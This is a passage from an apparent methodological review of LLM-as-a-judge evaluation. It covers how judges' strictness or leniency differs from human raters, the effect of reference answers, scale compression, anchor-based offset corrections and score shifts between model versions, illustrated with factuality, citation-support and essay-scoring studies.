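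Neither kappa nor pi shows the direction of a judge's errors. Suppose 70% of a set of answers are correct, and two judges each agree with people on 85% of the set. If one judge errs only by accepting wrong answers, it overstates accuracy by 15 points and its pi is 0.57. If the other accepts wrong answers as often as it rejects correct ones, it reports the right accuracy and its pi is 0.64.

### Taking the correct answer away

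*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that without one, they gave too much credit to incorrect answers. Adding the reference to the prompt reversed up to 85% of the verdicts, though that was the largest effect in any setting and not a typical one. On a subset that people had also marked, the reversals generally brought the judges closer to the human marks.

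In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) measured how including the correct answer in the prompt changes a judge's scores, for right and wrong answers separately. They had four small open-weight models rate the correct answer and one wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions from the benchmarks TruthfulQA, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each model rated both answers with and without the correct answer in the prompt.

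| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Mean rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
| Mean rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Gap between the means | 1.59 | 3.30 |

Without the correct answer, the judges rated wrong answers 0.72 points higher, as Kranti and Vajjala's results would suggest, but they also rated correct answers 0.99 points lower. The change in the overall mean therefore depends on the share of answers that are correct. If 20% of a system's answers were correct, removing the reference would raise its mean rating from 2.26 to 2.64. If 90% were correct, it would lower the mean from 4.57 to 3.75. The two effects cancel when about 42% are correct, and the offset between the means would then suggest that the reference made no difference.

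The improvement is probably exaggerated. The correct answer the judges rated was a word-for-word copy of the reference, so they could succeed by noticing that the two strings were identical. The rubrics also differed. Judges rated how truthful an answer was when they had no reference, and how consistent it was with the reference when they had one. Part of the improvement could come from the second task being easier.

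*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes that a judge without the reference works out its own answer and checks whether the answer being graded matches it. Suppose a judge would solve 70% of a set of four-option questions and spread its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options. It would accept 70% of correct answers but only 10% of wrong ones (0.3 / 3). On open questions, which have countless possible wrong answers, it would accept almost no wrong answers.

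Such a judge would mostly be too strict, so the hypothesis can explain why the judges marked down correct answers but not why they were generous to wrong ones. Their generosity makes more sense if some mistakes are more common than others. TruthfulQA's wrong answers, for example, are common misconceptions, which a judge may well believe too. A judge may also accept a plausible answer without working out its own.

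Numerical answers are especially hard to check without an answer key. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells, of which 20.4% were correct. Without the key, judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not reliably tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Even with the key, one judge was still too lenient and reported an accuracy of 32.5%.

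Other additions to the prompt can also change a judge's strictness, and the direction can vary by judge. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate the same answers with and without the opinions of six other respondents. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B tended to rate an answer higher when all six were right and lower when all six were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini did the opposite.

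### When the reference makes a judge too strict

A judge with a reference answer can also be too strict and reject correct answers that the reference doesn't cover. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared answers with references made 71 errors on 624 answers. They accepted five wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. Together, these errors lowered the share of answers marked correct by about 10 percentage points. Similarly, the judge in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) disagreed with the researchers' labels 14 times, and in 13 of those cases it had rejected a correct response.

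The problem grows with the number of acceptable answers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges on 500 pairs. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the reference answer nor the relevant background knowledge, 0.852 with the background knowledge alone, and 0.919 with the reference alone. With the reference, the judge wrongly flagged only 4.4% of correct answers, partly because a correct answer in this test repeats the reference.

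When the same researchers gave a judge a reference *summary*, it flagged more of the error-free sentences in other summaries as errors. A good summary can select different facts than the reference does, and the judge seems to have treated some of those differences as errors. The evidence for this increase is weak, since the increase was statistically significant under only one of the two scoring methods (p = 0.047 versus p = 0.133).

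*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a small judge that picks one of a fixed set of verdicts, and found a clearer contrast. With a reference, the judge was right 88% of the time on a benchmark whose questions have one correct answer. On a test of following precise instructions, where many different responses can pass, it was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

A judge may also fail to use the reference properly. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges become unreliable when the reference conflicts with what they learned in training. Some judges grading trivia even rejected answers that matched the reference word for word.

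### A search-using model against crowd workers

The comparisons so far have treated human labels or an answer key as correct, but Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) also checked the human labels in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) uses a language model to split a long answer into single facts, look each one up with Google Search and decide whether the results support it. SAFE and crowd workers gave the same label to 72% of some 16,000 facts. The researchers then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves, with full internet access. SAFE was right in 76 cases, the crowd workers were right in 19, and neither was right in five.

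By these figures, SAFE was about 16 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers across all the facts. Where they agreed, both were right or both were wrong, so those facts don't affect the difference. On the other 28%, SAFE was right 57 percentage points more often, and 0.28 × 57 is about 16. SAFE's absolute accuracy is unknown because nobody rechecked the facts on which they agreed.

The comparison also favoured SAFE because the crowd workers had checked the facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers could use the whole web. If Wikipedia didn't mention a true fact, a worker who marked it unsupported had followed the instructions but was counted as wrong. Some of SAFE's advantage therefore came from access to better evidence rather than from better judgment.

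### Cited passages in the TREC 2024 RAG track

Another comparison gave people and a model the same evidence. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of shared tests for search systems, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One part of the 2024 conference, the RAG track, tested systems that retrieve passages and cite them in their answers. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, report how trained NIST assessors and GPT-4o judged whether the first passage cited for a sentence supported it. (This is a different Thakur from the one who led the trivia study.)

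The answers came from 45 submissions on 36 topics. The assessors judged 22 topics without seeing a label from GPT-4o, and for the other 14 they saw its label and could change it. The mean in the last column counts full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0.

| Condition | Judge | Pairs | Full support | Partial support | No support | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Assessors | 6,742 | 41% | 25% | 35% | 0.53 |
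| From scratch | GPT-4o | 6,742 | 46% | 36% | 18% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o's label shown | Assessors | 4,165 | 44% | 26% | 31% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o's label shown | GPT-4o | 4,165 | 49% | 32% | 19% | 0.65 |

When the assessors worked from scratch, GPT-4o was more lenient than they were by 0.11, with the largest gap at the bottom of the scale. It assigned "no support" about half as often as they did, and in 15.1% of all pairs it assigned "partial support" where the assessor assigned "no support". The 45 submissions still ranked similarly whichever judge supplied the labels, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79.

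The assessors' labels exactly matched GPT-4o's in 56% of cases when they graded from scratch and 72% when they saw its label. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the label frequencies, rose from 0.33 to 0.57. Seeing the label probably pulled the assessors towards it, though the two conditions covered different topics, which may have differed in difficulty. If the label did influence them, the 72% overstates how well GPT-4o matches independent human judgment. Even when they saw the label, the assessors gave lower labels than GPT-4o on average, and the offset shrank only to 0.09.

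The researchers then sampled 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, and had another person judge them from scratch.

| Condition | New judge agreed with GPT-4o | New judge agreed with the assessor | New judge agreed with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-4o's label shown | 52% | 37% | 11% |

If the new judge was right, GPT-4o was about 9 percentage points more accurate than the assessors who worked from scratch (0.44 × 0.20). The new judge's kappa was also higher with GPT-4o (0.29) than with those assessors (−0.03). But these low values are a poor guide to how well any of the three judges would agree on ordinary pairs, because the sample contained only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessors had disagreed, so siding with one meant disagreeing with the other.

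The new judge also labelled half of the sampled pairs "full support", whereas the assessors had labelled 47% "no support". The assessors look strict compared with this person, and much of GPT-4o's apparent leniency may have been their strictness. For example, an assessor chose "no support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gave both ages. Assessors seem to have overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of passages. They also occasionally credited a passage with support it didn't provide, perhaps because they knew that the sentence was true and didn't notice that the passage left it out.

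GPT-4o was also too lenient in some cases and too strict in others. It sometimes ignored the end of a sentence and gave full support too readily. It chose "partial support" both for passages that shared only a theme with the sentence and for some that fully supported it.

Llama 3.1 405B also agreed with GPT-4o on these pairs, with a kappa of 0.60 in the from-scratch condition. This agreement is weaker evidence than the human judge's verdicts because language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated 55.8% of another judge's errors on long health answers, compared with 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

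### If the human labels are wrong

Calling a model lenient or strict describes how its labels differ from human labels, whichever are correct. GPT-4o, for example, gave higher support labels than the NIST assessors did. Using that difference to decide that the model needs correcting assumes that the assessors were right. An error-rate correction based on the assessors' labels would have made GPT-4o reproduce their oversights.

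How much this matters depends on how reliable the labels are. In the trivia study, individual markers differed from the majority on about 1.5% of answers. Errors of that size could account for GPT-4 Turbo's offset of −1.2 points, but not for Llama 3 8B's +13.3. In the TREC study, GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed on 44% of pairs, and another person sided with GPT-4o more often than with the assessors. Those labels are too unreliable to show that GPT-4o was too lenient.

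Human raters can also apply different rules without making mistakes. The trivia guidelines told markers to reject underspecified answers, such as "December" for "December 20". GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 34% of the underspecified ones, so it looked lenient on these. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the human raters were willing to accept underspecified answers if they were factually consistent. The judge in that study rejected some of them, so it looked strict. Overall, it rejected answers that people accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted answers that people rejected in 0.9%.

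An annotator's apparent accuracy can depend partly on which of two careful sets of human labels is treated as correct. *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026) compared two annotators who had marked passages in texts in six languages. The official labels were closer to the first annotator's in all six languages, but a reviewer's labels were not consistently closer to either annotator's.

Replacing people with a panel of models would not solve the problem. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three language models agreed with each other on legal analyses far more than three human annotators did, but their shared pattern differed from the human one. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* leaves out each annotator in turn and tests whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the omitted person does, so it doesn't treat any one person's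 judgments as the truth. But the test can't detect an error that all the annotators share, and a model would score worse for avoiding that error.

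## An essay-marking audit that measured strictness directly

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, concerns the quality of student essays, not factuality. It is relevant because every judge scored every essay, so any difference between two judges' average scores comes from the judges rather than the essays.

For the audit, Sunkavalli had 12 language models from four providers mark 977 Portuguese essays that students had written as practice for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. ENEM essays get up to 200 points for each of five competencies, so the total runs from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of the models also marked 1,400 English essays in four sets from ASAP, a 2012 competition in automated scoring. The twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study. Each model marked each essay at least three times. Sunkavalli pre-registered the main hypotheses and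 analyses before collecting data, but added the tests of remedies later.

The human scores are better for the English essays, which two trained raters marked independently. Each Portuguese essay has only one set of scores, from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them. The human scores determine the zero point for strictness, but they don't affect the differences in strictness between judges.

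### Same correlation, different strictness

On the ENEM essays, the judges' offsets ranged from +30 to −189 points. Every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. The table shows eight of the judges.

| Judge | Offset, ENEM (points of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores, ENEM | Mean offset, ASAP (% of the scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | −19.1 |
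| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | −21.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | −21.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | −18.4 |

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, but one scored the essays 149 points higher than the other on average. Someone who compared only their correlations would miss this difference.

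Averaging repeated scores doesn't remove the offset either. When a judge marked the same essay more than once, the scores had a standard deviation of about 43 points, and averaging three runs reduces that to about 25.

On the English essays, the average scores of the two trained raters differed by only 0.7 to 1.0% of the scale, depending on the set, while those of the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 15 to 33%. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the extremes of 11 raters are expected to lie further apart than two raters do (about 2.8 times as far, if strictness is normally distributed). Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the standard deviation among the judges was still 8 to 15 times the one implied by the two people. A single pair gives only a rough estimate of how much trained raters differ, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this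 large on all four sets.

A judge's strictness also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, but on the English ones it was slightly stricter than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Rewording the instructions barely changed the ranking of judges by strictness in Portuguese (a Kendall's tau of 0.89 between the two rankings) but changed it considerably in English (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones for the same essays changed some judges' strictness by more than half a standard deviation of the human scores.

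### Scale compression and regression to the mean

A single offset describes a judge well only if the judge is equally strict on weak and strong texts. On ENEM, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. This looks like scale compression, in which a judge overrates weak texts and underrates strong ones.

However, an accurate judge can produce the same pattern if the human scores contain errors. Some of the essays with the highest human scores were scored too high by chance, and an accurate judge will score those lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose 70% of the variance in a rater's scores reflects real quality and the rest is error. Essays that the rater puts 200 points above average are then only about 140 points above average in quality. An accurate judge scores them about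 140 points above average and therefore appears about 60 points too strict.

Scores from a second human rater can distinguish between the two explanations. The researcher groups the essays by the first rater's scores but compares the judge's scores with those of the second rater, whose errors are independent of the first rater's.

| Average score, relative to the mean | First rater | Second rater | Accurate judge | Judge that halves every distance from the mean |
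|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays the first rater scored high | +200 | +140 | +140 | +70 |
| Essays the first rater scored low | −200 | −140 | −140 | −70 |

The accurate judge now matches the second rater in both groups. The compressing judge still scores the strong essays 70 points too low and the weak ones 70 points too high.

Sunkavalli could run this test only on the English essays. All 11 judges compressed the scale on two of the four sets, and a third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which contained long narrative essays, the typical judge did the opposite, marking the stronger essays relatively more generously. The ENEM figures of +62 and −216 are therefore best read as upper limits on the compression there.

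Compression in this sense also differs from a narrow distribution. If we draw a straight line through a plot of judge scores against human scores, its slope is

slope = r × (sⱼ / sₕ)

where r is the correlation and sⱼ and sₕ are the standard deviations of the judge's and the human scores. A slope below 1 means that the judge's scores rise more slowly than the human ones. The audit's figures imply that sⱼ was about 137 points for a typical judge and sₕ about 180, and the average correlation was 0.515, so the slope is about 0.39. If the judges had spread their scores as widely as people did, it would still have been only 0.515. Most of the apparent compression on ENEM thus comes from the modest correlation, which errors in the human scores help to lower, and less of it from the judges' narrower spread.

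*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found similar slopes on 258 essays by learners of English, which two trained raters had scored from 1 to 5 on six traits. Three language models and two configurations of the decision model Jev had slopes of 0.29 to 0.44, compared with 0.50 for one rater's scores against the other's. This comparison favors the models because the study measured their slopes against the average of both raters, which is less noisy than one rater's score.

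### Correcting the offset

The simplest remedy is to have people score a sample of essays, called anchors, and add the average difference between the human and the judge's scores to all of the judge's scores. Sunkavalli measured the typical remaining error as the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which combines the offset with the spread of the individual differences:

RMSE² = offset² + (standard deviation of the differences)²

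Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an RMSE of 243 points and an offset of 189. Removing the offset entirely would still leave an RMSE of √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points, because the gap between the model's scores and the human scores varies from essay to essay.

The judges' average RMSE on essays outside the anchor sample was 191 points without correction, compared with a standard deviation of about 180 in the human scores. Correcting the offset reduced the RMSE to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100, so most of the benefit came from the first 10. Sunkavalli also tried linear equating, which stretches or shrinks the scores as well as shifting them, and equipercentile equating, which replaces a judge's score with the human score at the same percentile. The last column of the table is calculated from the averages above.

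| Correction with 100 anchors | RMSE (points) | Standard deviation of the corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 137 |
| Mean offset | 160 | 137 |
| Linear equating | 154 | 93 |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 | 180 |

Linear equating usually gives the judge's scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores. With a correlation of 0.515, that would produce an RMSE of 180 × √[2(1 − 0.515)], or about 177. A least-squares line, which predicts the human score from the judge's, would produce an RMSE of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or about 154. The audit's linear method was therefore probably a least-squares line. Any method that restores the full human spread, as equipercentile equating does, would have an RMSE of about 177 even with unlimited anchors, although Sunkavalli attributes that method's poor result to overfitting.

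A least-squares line gives the smallest errors on individual texts but bunches the scores around the mean. Matching the human spread brings the distribution of scores closer to the human one but increases the individual errors. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) aimed to match the distributions. They had judges rate how successful conversations were, and measured the distance between the judges' score distributions and the human one. With 32 randomly chosen anchors, correcting the offset reduced the average distance only from 0.70 to 0.66, while matching the mean and standard deviation reduced it to 0.51. Neither correction changed the order of the conversations, so the judges' rank correlations with people stayed as low as before, at 0.32 or less.

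A low slope in a least-squares correction also doesn't show that a judge compresses its scores towards the middle. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) predicts human scores as α + β × the judge's score and interprets a β far below 1 as compression. But a judge that ranked every text perfectly and halved every distance from the mean would have a β of 2. On ENEM, β would be about 0.68, mainly because the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores is modest.

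### What the correction does at a pass mark

The practical effect of an offset is clearest at a pass mark. Sunkavalli set one of 600 on ENEM and looked at Nova Lite, the strictest of the cheap judges. Without correction, 56% of all essays had a passing human score but a failing one from Nova Lite, and 1% had the reverse. Correcting the offset with 100 anchors cut the wrongful fails to 10% but raised the wrongful passes to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of the essays. Linear equating gave the same two percentages.

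For a single pass mark, adding 148 points to every score is the same as lowering the mark from 600 to 452, so this correction works like tuning the threshold of a yes-or-no fact checker. It can balance wrongful fails against wrongful passes but can't identify which essays the judge got wrong.

A shift worked better on the learners' essays in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, where raising every score by one level increased Jev's exact agreement with the human labels from 13.4% to 50.4%. This was close to the raters' 51.4% agreement with each other. The researchers chose the shift using the same essays they tested it on, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Another decision model, Perplexity's Decider, agreed with the labels 47.1% of the time without a shift, and the same increase would have slightly lowered its agreement.

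### New versions of the same judge

A correction is valid only for the model it was fitted to. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same ENEM essays. It measured agreement using quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Change of model | Change in mean score (points) | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
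| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | fell |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | unclear |

Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which strictness changes while agreement stays the same. This prediction was wrong, since agreement changed in four of the five pairs. But one can't tell from a change in agreement whether the new version is stricter or more lenient. A school that switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' average drop by 133 points with no change in their writing. Fitting a new correction to 100 anchors removed this false decline on average, although a single correction would typically be off by about 7 points.

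Detecting such a shift takes fewer essays. If both versions score the same 20 essays, the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of at most 104 points. The average difference then has a standard error of at most 23 points, which makes a shift of 133 points unmistakable. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two versions of Claude Opus needed about 100 essays.

The audit reached the models through a hosted service, so changes in the service could have contributed to the shifts. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this by running fixed copies of open-weight models, which rated proposals for machine-learning research. Their three pairs of models changed in three different ways:

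- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, on weak and strong proposals alike. An offset can largely correct the mean in such a case.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals (by 0.80 standard deviations) but more lenient on strong ones (by 0.43). Overall, the shift was only 0.11 and could have been chance. No single offset can correct a change like this.
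- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each one, and in a separate task without scores, the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones.

The Mistral model evidently detected differences between the proposals, but its scores didn't reflect them. Rewording the prompt increased the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, and it could still distinguish good work from bad on code reviews. A narrow score distribution can therefore be specific to one combination of model, prompt and task.

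Zhang and Yang tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter, and the Qwen result refutes it as a general rule. Among commercial models, though, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations.

### Whether strictness changes which judge looks best

Another pre-registered test in the audit checked whether differences in strictness distort the ranking of judges by their agreement with people. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offsets on half of the essays, removed them from its scores on the other half, and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the kappa scale, and chance alone could have produced reversals of up to 0.107.

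This null result is weak evidence that strictness doesn't matter for choosing a judge. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.18 to 0.38, so the test could detect a reversal only if it was at least about half as large as that range. The result also concerns the ranking of judges, not the ranking of the texts or systems they score.

### The direction of the offset in other tasks

Nearly all the judges in the audit were stricter than people, but this isn't a general property of language models. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five models and 26 payment experts scored explanations of the risks that different kinds of merchant pose. On a 10-point scale, the models' scores averaged 0.46 points higher than the experts'. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 56 points too strict on ENEM, scored its own explanation 0.20 points above the experts' average. GPT-5.1 scored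 its own 0.01 points below the experts' average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own 1.14 points above. The study covered only five texts, one by each model, so a different set could have produced a different average.

In peer review, whether models rated papers higher or lower than people did depended on the model and on the papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave higher ratings than people did to rejected papers, papers accepted as posters and papers chosen for talks. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated the papers chosen for talks lower than people did, but showed no significant difference on rejected papers or posters. Regression to the mean could explain some of the gap on talks, because conferences choose papers for talks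 partly for their high human ratings.

### What carries over to factuality ratings

The audit's statistical lessons apply to any scoring scale, but the sizes and directions of the offsets don't generalize, because they varied so much between languages, prompts and tasks.

It is also uncertain how well the remedies would work, because factuality scores often crowd the top of the scale. GPT-4o's offset on SummEval was −0.69, but adding 0.69 to all its ratings would push its 5s above the maximum, and capping them at 5 would leave an offset of about −0.23. In a related case, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) corrected a panel of language models that rated diagnoses more strictly than doctors did. The correction removed the average offset but squeezed the scores into a narrower range, because 5 was still the highest possible score.

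Anchors would also be less informative, because only about 18 of 100 randomly chosen SummEval summaries would have a rating below 5 from any expert. That is very few for estimating how strict a judge is on faulty summaries. A correction fitted to summaries that copy their source may also fail on summaries that paraphrase it. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fits a separate correction for each judge on each dataset, including a dataset that tests whether answers are grounded in their sources. This avoids assuming that offsets carry over between datasets, but people have to score part of every dataset.

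In some cases, no constant shift would be enough. One test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used long answers that three crowd workers had rated for factuality on a four-level scale. The human label was "entirely accurate" for 50 of 120 answers, while Jev gave that rating to 12 of the 118 it rated. Even after the researchers applied the best constant shift to both the judges' and the raters' scores, the judges' exact agreement with the labels was 12.7 points below the raters' agreement with each other. One answer claimed that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes. Two of the three workers rated it entirely accurate, but DeepSeek's assessment correctly stated that such televisions are LCD screens with LED backlighting.

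A factuality version of the audit would need many more faulty summaries than SummEval contains, and at least two independent expert ratings of every summary so that researchers could test for compression. They could then fit each correction to summaries from some systems and test it on summaries from others.
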